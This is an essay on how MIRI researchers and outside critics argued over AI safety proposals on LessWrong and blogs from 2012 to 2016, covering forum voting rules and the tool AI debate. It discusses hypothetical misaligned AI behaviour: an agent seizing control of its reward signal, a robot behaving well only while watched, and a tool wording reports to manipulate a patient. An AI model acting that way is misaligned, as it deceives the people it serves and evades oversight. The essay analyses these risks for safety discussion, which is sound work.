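# How outside proposers and MIRI researchers argued over AI safety proposals on blogs and LessWrong, 2012–2016

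## Who took part, and what MIRI planned to build

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. It was called the Singularity Institute until early 2013. Between 2012 and 2016 its staff argued in public with outsiders, including several AI researchers and a charity evaluator, about how to make such an AI safe. They argued in blog posts and comment threads, above all on LessWrong, a forum about rationality that MIRI maintained, and very little in academic journals.

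According to the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, founded the institute in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its mission was to "ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", and in 2011 it believed it was the only organisation dedicated to catastrophic risks from AI. The institute was small. MIRI's *2012 winter matching challenge* (2012) set a target of $230,000, half of it from donors who had promised to match other people's gifts, and listed hiring two researchers among the year's accomplishments. The year before, the institute had estimated that a lasting $500,000 increase in donations would pay for two more full-time researchers, a summer programme and some prizes.

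Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser did much of the public writing in 2012. Yudkowsky's essays on human reasoning had drawn many of LessWrong's readers to the site. Muehlhauser had become executive director in November 2011. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he recounted that he had hesitated to apply even as an unpaid visiting fellow, but was running the institute nine months after his first contact with it. MIRI (2014) later announced Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares as new staff for the mathematics, and Robby Bensinger as a part-time writer who would work with Yudkowsky to describe open problems. Soares succeeded Muehlhauser as director in 2015, and Jessica Taylor joined the research staff that year.

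### The plan for a Friendly AI

MIRI wanted to see a "Friendly AI" built, meaning a very capable AI whose goals are good for humanity. This first required a theory of how such a system could have the right goals and keep them as it changed. Solving open problems in that theory was the first of three core strategies in the 2011 plan, though the institute had spent most of its twelve years on conferences and on gathering supporters. Muehlhauser announced the turn to research in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). He wrote that the community was now large enough to hire from. The institute had also sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and would put most of the proceeds into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team", for which it still had to find mathematicians.

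The AI's goals would take the form of a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. Since the agent rarely knows for certain what an action *a* will lead to, it multiplies the number U(*o*) of every possible outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the largest sum, Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*). Anything the designers forgot to include in the utility function has no effect on this sum.

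MIRI worried so much about forgotten items because there might be no second chance to add them. A seed AI is the first program its makers write, which then improves itself. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) thought that an "intelligence explosion", which people on the forum called FOOM, might follow soon after AI reached the human level and end in systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. If that happens, a mistake in the seed AI's goals may carry over into every later version.

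Many people who took MIRI seriously did not accept FOOM. The economist Robin Hanson, who expected slower and more widely shared growth, had debated it at length with Yudkowsky, and MIRI published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Some expressed their doubts as probabilities. In the comments on *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012), the first post in Muehlhauser's series on strategy, one participant cited estimates from memory by researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks. According to the commenter, they gave each step (AI this century, then FOOM, then disaster) a probability between 20% and 80%, and the product came to about 10–20%.

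Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004 that the AI itself should work out which numbers its utility function should hold. Under his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), it would pursue what people would want if they knew more, were wiser and were more the people they wished to be. Muehlhauser, quoted on the blog Afflictor, argued that it would be a mistake to freeze today's values into a machine, because most people today think morals have improved since ancient Greece, which kept slaves, and today's values are presumably unfinished too. CEV is a case of indirect normativity, which means giving an AI a procedure for finding the right goals instead of the goals themselves.

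The procedure depends heavily on people's extrapolated wishes being "coherent". Another commenter on *AI Risk and Opportunity* objected that human preferences behave like a chaotic system, in which small initial differences produce very different results later. If so, different people's wishes might diverge as the AI extrapolates them, leaving it little to act on. The commenter called the expectation that they will converge a bold prediction, which seems fair.

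Nobody knew how to program CEV, and MIRI's researchers worked on more basic problems. Muehlhauser gave examples when a forum user asked what a mathematician of Terence Tao's calibre could do for the institute. One was how an agent can make good decisions when it can edit the code it uses to make them. Another was how an AI can have preferences about the outside world instead of about a reward signal. A third was how an AI can keep the same utility function when its picture of the world changes. For example, if its goal mentions people and it later comes to describe everything in terms of particles, something has to determine which arrangements of particles count as people.

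Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász spent one week in November 2012 working on a single problem in Berkeley. The institute mainly wanted to learn how large a team should be and whether such problems were tractable. The participants judged their result to be worth one to three papers.

It is less clear whether MIRI meant to build the AI itself. Holden Karnofsky, the charity evaluator, asked about this at a meeting in October 2013, transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, "so our mission: just go do it". He allowed that the work did not have to happen "in MIRI's basement", but he had never had much hope of approaching some careless project thirty years later with a set of results that would make its AI safe. He thought that whoever built the AI would have to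 design it for safety from the start.

### A goal written down and a goal learned

That conviction set MIRI apart from many of its critics. MIRI took the formal-agent approach, which means working out mathematically how an ideal agent should reason, decide and modify itself, before building one. The learning-based approach tries to get safe behaviour from systems that learn from data, feedback or human judgement.

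A household robot illustrates both. Suppose its maker defines its goal as one point for every square metre of clean floor. The robot can sweep fast and clean 40 square metres, with an even chance of breaking a vase, or sweep carefully and clean 38. The rule doesn't mention the vase, so the robot compares 40 with 38 and sweeps fast. If the maker adds a penalty of 10 points for a broken vase, the fast option falls to 40 − 0.5 × 10 = 35, and the robot sweeps carefully. A mathematician can prove things about this robot because its goal is written explicitly, but somebody has to think of everything in the house that it might harm, including the vase and the cat.

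Now suppose the maker writes no such rule. Instead, the owner presses a green or red button after each job, and the robot builds a statistical model of what earns a green press. It can learn about the vase without anyone mentioning vases. But it may have learned to spare vases in general or only while the owner is in the room, and the record of button presses may fit both.

The same difference came up at the October 2013 meeting, though the two sides were closer than one might expect. Muehlhauser thought the quickest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", built very differently from a system designed for safety. He compared a system designed for safety to autopilot software, where engineers choose an architecture that lets them guarantee limits on its behaviour. Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in machine learning, saw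 the difference as a matter of degree and thought that the more technical work people do on safety, the later in development they can add it. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, asked whether a vision system trained by statistical learning would already be unsafe as part of a Friendly AI.

Yudkowsky replied that he was basically not worried, provided that people understood the algorithm well and that it only formed beliefs about the world. He was nervous about systems that choose policies because they worked in past trials, especially when those policies govern how the system rewrites itself. He argued that ten thousand successful runs in a simulation don't guarantee success on the first run outside it, because the circumstances differ, and for a superintelligence they would differ enormously. Steinhardt doubted that such a blind method would work well enough to be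 dangerous. Yudkowsky answered that human brains are also just what worked the last few million times, and that they do work, though they break all the time.

MIRI's founder accepted some use of learning inside an AI, but he did not trust learning to handle the AI's goals or self-modification. He also doubted that a statistical testing procedure could give anyone even 90% confidence in a superintelligence. Steinhardt wanted less reliance on formal proof, and Muehlhauser pointed out that engineers do not rely on proof alone even for a Mars rover.

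### How far outside the outsiders were

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, held no post at MIRI. He was the closest to independent of the people discussed here, but he was familiar with MIRI's research. The December 2012 newsletter listed his updateless decision theory, a proposal about how an agent should choose its policy, among the original work on LessWrong, and Muehlhauser began *AI Risk and Opportunity* with a question from Wei Dai.

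Karnofsky's interest in MIRI was partly professional, as he had co-founded GiveWell, which investigates charities and advises donors where to give. In a 2010 GiveWell blog post, he had already written that he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors, but that he would attend its conference and was open to changing his mind. He later became chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, according to the Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky* page. MIRI had a financial reason to answer him carefully, which it did not have with most commenters.

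Four of the outsiders were researchers with their own ideas about how minds work or how to build them. Pei Wang was at Temple University, and Richard Loosemore was at Wells College in New York State. Ben Goertzel led an open-source project to build a general AI and had earlier had the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. Bill Hibbard, an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, won a $1,000 prize from the institute in 2012 for his paper *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*. The newsletter that reported the prize also named him as a research associate.

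Research associates drew no salary, though the institute might cover their travel to a conference where they presented relevant work, as someone answering for the institute explained in the LessWrong thread *The Singularity Institute is expanding its research program*. Joshua Fox signed as a "Singularity Institute Research Associate" on *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper he wrote with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which the journal Topoi published in 2013. The University of Louisville's library record of the paper gives only the institute's name beside Fox's, so a reader could easily take him for an employee. The list of publications in Fox's *AI Risk* also includes an earlier paper, from 2010, with Carl Shulman, whom the institute hired as a researcher in 2011.

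Kaj Sotala was a MIRI employee for part of the period, as one of the two researchers hired in 2012, so his criticisms from that time are a colleague's, even if they sound independent. Christiano is the hardest to classify as an insider or outsider, because he was a graduate student at Berkeley who published his own ideas about AI safety on his blog but had also taken part in the November 2012 workshop. In October 2013 he was still developing the workshop's result, a way for a formal system to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, and writing it up for a journal.

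Some outsiders also joined MIRI. The December 2012 newsletter listed Fallenstein's posts on logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted) as community research. The same issue named Fallenstein a research associate, and fifteen months later MIRI announced that it had hired Fallenstein. In March 2011, before he was even an intern, Muehlhauser wrote a LessWrong post urging the institute to publish in mainstream journals. By the end of the year he was its director and had come to think the opposite. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) credits the institute's visiting fellows programme with creating the Bay Area's LessWrong community, which then supplied MIRI with staff. These moves make it harder to count who persuaded whom, because MIRI could hire a critic whose work it liked, and any later agreement between them would be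 between colleagues.

### Where they argued

LessWrong was the main venue. The institute maintained the site, and its salaried staff wrote much of the core content, as the *2012 Winter Fundraiser for the Singularity Institute* (2012) stated. The site was therefore not neutral. By the institute's count, it had more than 100,000 unique visitors a month in 2011, and that year's strategic plan named it as a place to recruit supporters and solve problems jointly. Readers' votes decided how prominently a post or comment appeared.

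Muehlhauser preferred this to journals for practical reasons. Publication takes four months to two years, much of an author's work comes after acceptance, and reviewers dislike ideas that sound weird. Yudkowsky's blog posts also had more readers than the journals. Muehlhauser could point to one success, in which Yudkowsky posted open problems in decision theory, forum members proposed solutions, and the work continued in a workshop and on a mailing list.

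A forum user, Bugmaster, asked what the institute actually did, given that it neither submitted its work to peers in the field nor built anything. Muehlhauser called this a good question and his own biggest concern, in a post collected with MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2011). He estimated that 30 to 40 papers still needed to be written. Their arguments were scattered across blog posts, emails and people's heads, so an outsider who wanted to criticise MIRI's position often had to reconstruct it first.

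MIRI published announcements, strategic analyses and interviews on its own blog. Other people posted longer or less finished proposals on personal blogs, and forum members then brought these into their discussions. In the thread under *AI Risk and Opportunity*, for instance, a commenter recommended Christiano's posts on "formal instructions" as a possible way forward if the first powerful AIs only answered questions. The last venue to appear was Arbital, a website of explanatory pages that allowed comments, where Yudkowsky wrote up much of his thinking on AI safety from 2015 onwards.

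## How LessWrong ranked and hid criticism

Anyone could register on LessWrong and answer a MIRI researcher's post within minutes. The comment started at zero, and readers voted it up or down by one point each, without giving names or reasons. As Maxwell explained in *FAQ*, a guide for new users, the votes on everything a person wrote added up to their karma. Votes on posts in Main, the more prominent of the site's two sections, counted ten times as much. An author gained 12 points for a proposal that ended at 12 in the ordinary Discussion section, but lost 50 for one that ended at −5 in Main.

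An outsider needed 20 karma to post a proposal to Main, a minimum that Yudkowsky (2009) announced in *Posting now enabled* during the site's first weeks. Posting to Discussion required only a few points.

LessWrong indented each reply under the comment it answered, down to ten levels, and readers had to open another page to see deeper replies. They could sort comments by score, and the software collapsed any comment that scored below a threshold until a reader clicked to open it. Some regular users followed Recent Comments, a list of new comments from across the site. A reply to a year-old post was most likely to find readers through that list.

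Maxwell asked users to vote for comments that improved their picture of the world, whether or not they agreed. In practice, users also voted for comments they enjoyed. By one user's rough tally, which the user admitted might exaggerate slightly, jokes in the threads about Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction got about 20 points, technical corrections in serious discussions got about 1, and badly worded technical remarks got about −5.

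Maxwell told dissenters that thoughtful and informed disagreement almost always gained votes, sometimes a great many. But he listed three claims that called for a lot of homework first: that one's god exists, that there is a universally compelling morality, and that one has an easy way to make superintelligent AI safe. An outside proposer could easily seem to be making the third claim.

### The two rules of 2012

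Yudkowsky thought in 2012 that trolling had got worse, and the site introduced two rules against it. The first took 5 karma from anyone who replied to a comment with a score of −3 or below. The reply still started at zero, so its author needed five upvotes to regain the lost karma. Answering that reply carried no penalty, so a long discussion could follow a single penalized reply. On one day while only this rule was in force, all the highest-scoring comments were replies to heavily downvoted ones.

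Under the second rule, once a comment fell to −4, the site removed it and every reply beneath it from Recent Comments and deducted 5 karma for each new reply at any depth. The site also removed replies written before the comment reached −4, but deducted no karma for them. One user tested the rule by trying to reply to a comment at +12 that answered a comment at −9, and the site displayed its warning about the penalty.

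Another user reported that a single downvote could now hide a whole discussion from Recent Comments. The user had seen a comment by Wei Dai at the top of that list, in a kind of argument they wanted less of. They went eight levels up the thread to a comment by wedrifid, which had a score of −3 and 38 comments beneath it, and downvoted it. The score fell to −4, and the discussion disappeared from the list. The user did dislike the opening words of wedrifid's comment, but had looked for it because of its position in the thread.

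The argument was about conduct on the forum, not AI, and another commenter was glad it was gone. But Wei Dai said he had got useful information from it, even if he had lost some of his composure towards the end.

Yudkowsky defended the rules by arguing that someone who posts to annoy people and gets twenty earnest replies will do it again, so the people who reply are part of the cause. Others added that good answers kept bad threads going and crowded better discussions out of Recent Comments. Yudkowsky's main example was a user called eridu, who had set off very long threads about radical feminism and ended with −243 karma. He was fairly sure that eridu was trolling. Some users thought eridu was sincere, and Wei Dai thought eridu could be both sincere and trolling.

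The 5-karma penalty for replying to low-scored comments affected replies to unpopular views as well as to trolls, since both could end up at −4. One user had already lost karma twice for answering comments that, in this user's opinion, people had voted down only because they disagreed. Another pointed out that anyone who wanted to answer a comment at −3 now had a reason to vote it up first, whatever its quality. Newcomers would also find it harder to learn why their comments had been voted down, since anyone who explained would lose 5 karma. Several users said they had hardly seen any trolling and asked for evidence that it had increased.

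One suggestion was to penalize only replies to people whose karma over the past 30 days was negative. Yudkowsky did not adopt it, which seems a mistake, at least for disputes about AI safety. A critic with a long record of decent comments may write an unpopular one, and the reply to it may be the most useful comment in the thread. Richard Loosemore, for one, came to believe the forum was suppressing his criticism.

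### A few determined voters

Four votes are not many on such a busy site, and a single user could badly damage a critic's whole record. Sotala, in *[meta] Policy for dealing with users suspected/guilty of mass-downvote harassment?*, published a message from a site developer, who had found that one user had downvoted over half of another user's comments, hundreds in all. The next most frequent downvoter of the same person had cast 15 downvotes.

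The site limited each person's downvotes to four times their karma, so someone who earned 10 points a month for a year would have 120 karma and could still cast 480 downvotes. Other users reported similar experiences, including one who had received ten downvotes a day for months. Sotala had the power to moderate, but his only instructions were to fight spam, so he asked the forum what to do. Under LessWrong's much later rules, described in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, a person whose recent karma falls to −15 can publish only one post a week. The restriction applies only if at least four different people cast the downvotes, so one user can't trigger it alone.

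A commenter on Sotala's post cited research on whether downvotes improve people's writing. It covered about 140 million votes on 42 million comments in four large news communities. People whose comments were downvoted went on to write more comments, and worse ones, while those whose comments were upvoted did not improve significantly. The result may not carry over to LessWrong, which, unlike the news sites, collapsed unpopular comments and stopped people with very low karma from posting.

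### Gwern's experiment

Votes may also depend on earlier votes. In the comments under Yudkowsky's 2009 announcement, Sotala described feeling driven to upvote a comment with a relatively high score. In February 2012 a user called Grognor noticed that the first comment on many of the highest-scoring articles began with "upvoted". Those comments may have brought in votes, or good articles may have attracted both the comments and the votes.

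In *LW anchoring experiment*, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who often posted on the site, used coin tosses to distinguish between the two explanations. Gwern registered a second account and recruited some other frequent authors. Whenever one of them published an article, they tossed a coin. On heads, the second account commented "Upvoted" with a stock reason, such as "very interesting". On tails, it commented "Downvoted" with a reason such as "not very interesting". It did not actually vote. Gwern recorded each article's score 30 days later. Gwern planned to continue for a year but had lost interest by September, with results for 17 articles.

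The eight articles with a favourable first comment averaged 44.0 points, and the nine with an unfavourable one averaged 20.8. One of the eight, by the writer Yvain, scored 120, and without it that group's average drops to 33.1. Gwern compared the two groups by rank so that no single high score could decide the result. If the planted comments made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 11% of the time, or 20% without Yvain's article.

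Gwern also fitted a Poisson model, a standard model for counts, and got a probability of about two in a million even without the outlier. That figure is unreliable because the model assumes that the variance of the scores roughly equals their mean, but for the articles with unfavourable comments the variance is about 137 and the mean about 21. This mismatch makes chance differences look far more significant than they are.

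Gwern acknowledged that there was little data, that extreme scores made some of the tests doubtful, and that a difference of 10 points was probably too small to drive anyone away from the site. The experiment also had no articles without a planted comment, so even if the effect is real, nobody can tell whether praise raised the scores or criticism lowered them.

Gwern estimated that the planted praise scored −0.3 on average and the planted criticism −6.4, though both were equally empty. Gwern took this to mean that readers were hostile to poorly thought-out criticism, and that the forum's reputation for hostility was a bit overblown. But readers were much kinder to poorly thought-out praise. The average unfavourable comment also fell below −4, where the site collapsed comments, so some readers may never have seen it.

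Gwern quotes a much larger randomised experiment, *Social Influence Bias*, run on a site where people vote on news. Artificial upvotes raised final ratings by 25% on average, while users corrected the artificial downvotes. On LessWrong, fewer people were likely to correct a downvote once the comment had sunk to −4 and its thread had left Recent Comments.

### Compared with journal review

LessWrong readers could vote an objection down without giving a reason, and nobody checked whether they knew the subject. MIRI's staff could ignore an objection, and their post would stay up unchanged. At a journal, an editor normally picks a few specialists to review a paper and asks them to give reasons for their judgments. The author has to answer their objections, and often revise the paper, before the editor will publish it.

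MIRI also had a stake in these arguments. Its researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about AI on LessWrong, answered critics there and had the main say over the site's rules. A journal editor with such a stake in a paper would normally hand it to a colleague.

In return, an outsider with no degree could publicly put an objection directly to Yudkowsky. Threads stayed open, and Maxwell told users it was worth commenting even on very old posts. Referees' reports usually remain private, but anyone could read an objection on LessWrong years later, even if the software had collapsed it. However, moderators could remove comments altogether. Yudkowsky had removed eridu's comments and later restored them, partly to show what the new rules were for.

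### Fewer readers and a separate forum

LessWrong's audience was shrinking. Rice released the site's daily traffic figures in *LessWrong analytics post*. Total page views for October fell from about 807,000 in 2012 to 640,000 in 2013, 560,000 in 2014, 423,000 in 2015 and 295,000 in 2016, a drop of 63% in four years. October visits fell by 47% over the same period, from about 310,000 to 165,000, so people were also reading fewer pages per visit.

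The 2012 rules cannot have started the decline. *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)* dates its start to early 2012, and a moderator's remarks indicate that the penalty for replies was introduced after June. The charts in *[Meta] The Decline of Discussion* show the number of posts in the Discussion section falling from 2011, though the average score per post held fairly steady.

Users in that thread offered several explanations. One blamed readers for being too quick to scold authors who posted something in the wrong section. Another thought good writers preferred their own blogs, where MIRI could not interfere. A third observed that influential people around MIRI, including Yudkowsky, either read the site little or posted without answering comments, and suspected that answering would lower their status. This user was guessing about motives, but Yudkowsky had moved much of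 his writing to Facebook, and later to Arbital. By 2016, according to a wiki page now on the AI Alignment Forum, the community was far less active than it had once been. In 2018, a commenter on Said's charts in *History of LessWrong* missed the days of hundreds of comments a day, and found it strange that posts on AI alignment now drew fewer comments than posts on decision theory had then.

MIRI created a separate forum for technical work. Anyone could read it, but at first only invited members could post or comment. Its opening post, *Welcome!*, explained that Friendly AI research had never been entirely on topic at LessWrong. A separate forum also avoided the embarrassment of academics being sent to LessWrong and wondering why people were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter beside the posts on decision theory, which had happened before, according to the announcement in the LessWrong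 thread *New forum for MIRI research*. MIRI launched the forum publicly in March 2015 with *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015). Many of the early users came from a closed email group on decision theory or had written relevant posts on LessWrong, according to *Welcome, new contributors!*. The AI Alignment Forum superseded it in 2018, according to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* page.

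On the new forum, MIRI's researchers no longer faced a crowd of voters, but the range of topics was also narrower. The first version of the rules excluded recent advances in artificial intelligence and machine learning, and anything nobody could yet model mathematically. One critic in *New forum for MIRI research* called this an "anti-rationalist ivory tower" and refused to take part. The critic wanted safety research to start from working systems, such as the recommendation engines that show whisky adverts to alcoholics, and complained that there was nowhere to discuss practical safety.

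Someone who worked for MIRI replied that a post on whether deep learning can learn human values would be welcome. They thought researchers should first design a Friendly AI assuming unlimited computing power, then ask which practical algorithms could substitute for the parts that needed it. The critic answered that real general AIs would probably be a patchwork of techniques that looked nothing like such a design. The organisers softened the rule to exclude only "general advances" with no direct bearing on MIRI's topics, and replaced the demand for mathematics with a ban on "non-technical philosophizing".

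## Karnofsky's tool AI proposal and MIRI's reply

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) advised donors to withhold money from MIRI. LessWrong readers eventually gave the essay 329 points, while MIRI's first formal reply, published a month later, got 152. Karnofsky's best-known argument was that MIRI had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called tool AI. It would calculate and display options and leave all action to people. He had worked out the idea a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype and who supported MIRI.

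### A program that only reports

The exchange in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) began with a phone call on 10 May 2011 and continued by email until late June. On the phone, Karnofsky asked why a computer that could calculate the results of different actions couldn't simply report them. Tallinn replied that the calculation itself might be dangerous, because the machine might turn the planet into computing hardware to find or check its answer. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call, doubted that the terms "friendly" and "unfriendly" would apply to whatever AI people eventually built.

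Three days later Karnofsky sent Tallinn a two-line program that predicts the outcome of a hypothetical action and prints the prediction. He compared it to arithmetic, where computers overtook people very quickly without rewriting their own code. He thought that if researchers understood how people turn data into predictions, they could run the same method on faster hardware with more data.

He sent the full program on 18 May. Suppose someone asks it for the cheapest way to get rid of an illness.

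1. The program turns the request into a utility function, which here gives high numbers to outcomes where the person is well and has spent little.
2. It takes one action, such as a course of some drug, from a fixed list of all possible actions.
3. A prediction function works out the outcome of that action from a fixed set of data.
4. The utility function gives the outcome a number.
5. If the number is the highest so far, the program remembers the action. It then returns to step 2 until it has tried the whole list.
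6. It reports the action it remembered, with predictions for different times and conditions, and stops.

The program reports the action *a* that maximizes U(*f*(*a*, *D*)), where *f* is the prediction function and *D* is the data. An agent could follow the same steps except the last, carrying out the action instead of reporting it.

Karnofsky thought only the prediction function had to do anything that people and computers couldn't already do. He asked Tallinn which function worried him, and it was this one. They had defined the program as a general AI and put nearly all of its intelligence into the prediction function, which Tallinn later called "a rug" with all the potential problems swept under it.

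Karnofsky expected people to understand this function before they built it. A chess program can teach itself by trial and error because its makers can simulate chess perfectly. But nobody can simulate the whole world, so he thought someone would first have to work out what general intelligence consists of. This expectation has not held up well, since developers now train general-purpose models on huge amounts of text and only partly understand how the models reach their answers.

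Tallinn also argued that a safe tool would be easy to turn into something dangerous. Someone could write a short "master" program that repeatedly queries the tool for the data to send over the internet to achieve some goal, and then sends that data. His example goal was removing the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that this was probably easy to do and that a tool would be enormously dangerous in the wrong hands. But he didn't think MIRI's research would help, because a greedy or malicious owner would ignore it, and a well-meaning owner who accepted checks by other people would be safe without it.

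At the end of their exchange, Tallinn compared their views using rough odds. He took Karnofsky to be at least 99% sure that the first general AI would be a tool of this kind, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AI. Tallinn himself gave less than 10% to all three being true, and probably less than 1% after weighing further evidence. Karnofsky answered that Tallinn's summary wasn't exactly his position, though it might be close enough. He thought it more likely that narrower AIs would make MIRI's work obsolete before anyone built a general one. For example, an AI that was superhuman only at philosophy could quickly redo everything MIRI had done.

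### The essay of May 2012

Karnofsky did not trust any plan that had to work the first time. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% even if MIRI had a formal argument that its AI was Friendly and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and qualified people had checked it. He quoted Wei Dai's comment that cryptographers still publish faulty security proofs after decades of practice, and that proving an AI Friendly looks harder.

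With a tool, people could look at the plan, change the settings and run the program again before anything happened in the world. They could even use it to test a utility function they meant to give an agent later. Karnofsky also thought programmers would build tools by default. Google Maps scores several routes and shows the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. IBM's Watson, which had won the television quiz Jeopardy! in 2011, could answer questions by itself, but it could equally well list its top candidate answers with a score for each. In his view, MIRI had to explain why general AI would be different.

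Karnofsky complained that MIRI simply assumed an advanced AI would be an agent. People had recommended Muehlhauser and Salamon's overview to him as the clearest statement of MIRI's position. It mentioned an "Oracle AI", which only answers questions, and for its dangers cited a paper that, as Karnofsky read it, treated the oracle as an agent locked in a box. He also knew of another kind of oracle, one carefully designed to want to answer helpfully. He insisted that a tool is neither of these. It may misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but it has no reason to deceive anyone because it has no wishes.

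Some people had told Karnofsky that a tool would have to collect data, and that collecting data was a kind of action. He replied that the data could stay fixed and that the tool could recommend collecting more. Others had told him that people racing for power would build agents anyway. He answered that such people would not slow down for Friendliness theory either, and that the remedy was security measures to stop them.

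The program Karnofsky had sent Tallinn contains a utility function and searches for the action that scores highest. He claimed that the program finishes maximising before it starts to display the results. The tool's safety therefore depends heavily on how the display step, step 6, works, and he said little about that beyond comparing it to a route map.

Karnofsky committed to reading up to 50,000 words that MIRI formally approved as its response, though he did not promise to read every comment. That commitment gave MIRI a good reason to answer in full posts.

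### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, answered only this part of the essay, with contributions from Muehlhauser and Carl Shulman. He first denied that tool AI would make MIRI's expertise useless. His example was AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations and picks the actions that promise the most reward. A specialist of the kind MIRI wanted to train would see from Hutter's equations that this agent would try to seize control of its own reward signal. Yudkowsky thought that a tool would need the same kind of specialist, because it too would have a model of the world and would have to find its user in that model. If the tool never modified itself, that would remove only one part of the specialist's work.

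This argument is a convincing defence of the profession, but it is less helpful for judging whether MIRI's specialists were working on the right problems. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he would emphasise self-modification less if he knew in advance that nobody would use it.

He then pointed out that the program tries every possible action, which even Google Maps does not do. To build a route planner, he would start with A*, a search method that extends the most promising partial routes first. If that were too slow, he would use a weighted version, which may miss the best route but stays within a known factor of its length. With a factor of 1.5, it might return a 150-kilometre route when the best is 100 kilometres. For general problems there is no such guarantee, and the answer depends partly on which plans the search finds easily.

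A tool that outdid people might also have to do research of its own. Computer scientists took about 15 years to prove that some positions of Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They did this by inventing and running new algorithms. A tool that improved on their solutions would have to do the same, which would make it much more than a prediction formula.

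Yudkowsky said nobody had explained how four parts of a tool AI would work: understanding what the user wants, modelling the world, finding plans without trying them all, and explaining the chosen plan. He dwelt on the explanation, which Karnofsky had treated as the easy part. If someone asks why the chess computer Deep Blue chose a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible moves. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, the user can't check that the protein will fold as predicted. The designers might then require reports that people can understand, but the tool would have to choose its words for their effect on the reader.

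A hypothetical case illustrates the risk. A patient on a long course of treatment asks whether they will recover, and the tool evaluates three reports.

| Report | Chance that it proves true once the patient has read it | Patient's predicted satisfaction, 0–10 |
|---|---|---|
| "You will recover within a year." | 70% | 6 |
| "You will be dead within a month, whatever you do." | 95% | 0 |
| "You will be well by Friday." | 5% | 9 |

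If the designers score reports by accuracy, the tool predicts death. The patient despairs and stops the treatment, which makes the report true. If they score reports by satisfaction, the tool predicts recovery by Friday. Neither rule leads the tool to give the first report, which is the one most patients would want.

Yudkowsky took his example from a forum user, Viliam_Bur. In it, someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool replies that death is near and certain. The person then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Another user objected in the thread where the example first appeared, *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, that a tool would probably find its answer separately from deciding how to present it. It would then predict the patient's future without counting the effect of its own report. In the table, the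 chance of death within a month might then fall from 95% to 10%, and the first report would have the highest figure, 70%.

Someone else in the thread doubted that designers would get this separation automatically. A general predictor learns about everything that affects the patient, including its own reports. Karnofsky's program leaves this question open. The example shows that designers would have to prevent such reports deliberately, but not that doing so is impossible.

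Yudkowsky's third answer addressed the complaint that MIRI had neglected an obvious idea. Tool AI had not been obvious to pioneers of AI such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, and the leading textbook discussed the risks of AI for three and a half pages without suggesting it. Other people had other favourite solutions, like merging humans with machines. Most software also doesn't wait for a person's approval. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without asking the driver, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. These examples weaken Karnofsky's claim that tools are the default, but they only excuse MIRI for not having discussed tool AI before. Karnofsky also wanted to know whether it was a good idea.

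Finally, Yudkowsky argued that full-time specialists should judge such designs, just as GiveWell's staff specialise in judging charities. They would have to understand exactly what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion. Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought about this a good deal but had made little progress in stating it precisely. Neither he nor Karnofsky answered this question, which was probably the most important one in their debate because Karnofsky's proposal depends on human approval for its safety.

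### AIXI with a printer

Karnofsky responded in the comments with a more exact proposal. He supposed that someone could build an efficient approximation of AIXI. The program would compute its best policy, print that policy in readable form by a fixed method and answer questions about the effects, but it would have no code for carrying anything out. If the policy looked destructive, the developers would adjust the program and try again. They would automate more of the process only after many good results. He preferred this to working out a theory of Friendliness before any general AI existed, because it allowed experiments.

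Yudkowsky replied that AIXI can't represent the kind of goal Karnofsky had in mind. Its utility function covers only its own sense data, so it can aim for a certain picture on its camera but not for a certain state of the world. He also described a much simpler problem set in the Game of Life, a grid where cells switch on and off by fixed rules and small patterns called gliders travel across the board. Even with unlimited computing power, nobody knew how to specify a program with the goal of making gliders that was also free to discover what its world was made of.

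He also saw a problem with printing the plans, since AIXI's plans are bare output signals and its models of the world might use concepts that no human would recognise. The tool would also have to select which effects to report. For example, it might have two plans for getting someone's grandmother out of a burning house, one of which would destroy her music collection. If its model of human values leaves out music, it may not mention this. It couldn't solve the problem by listing every effect, because it would never finish.

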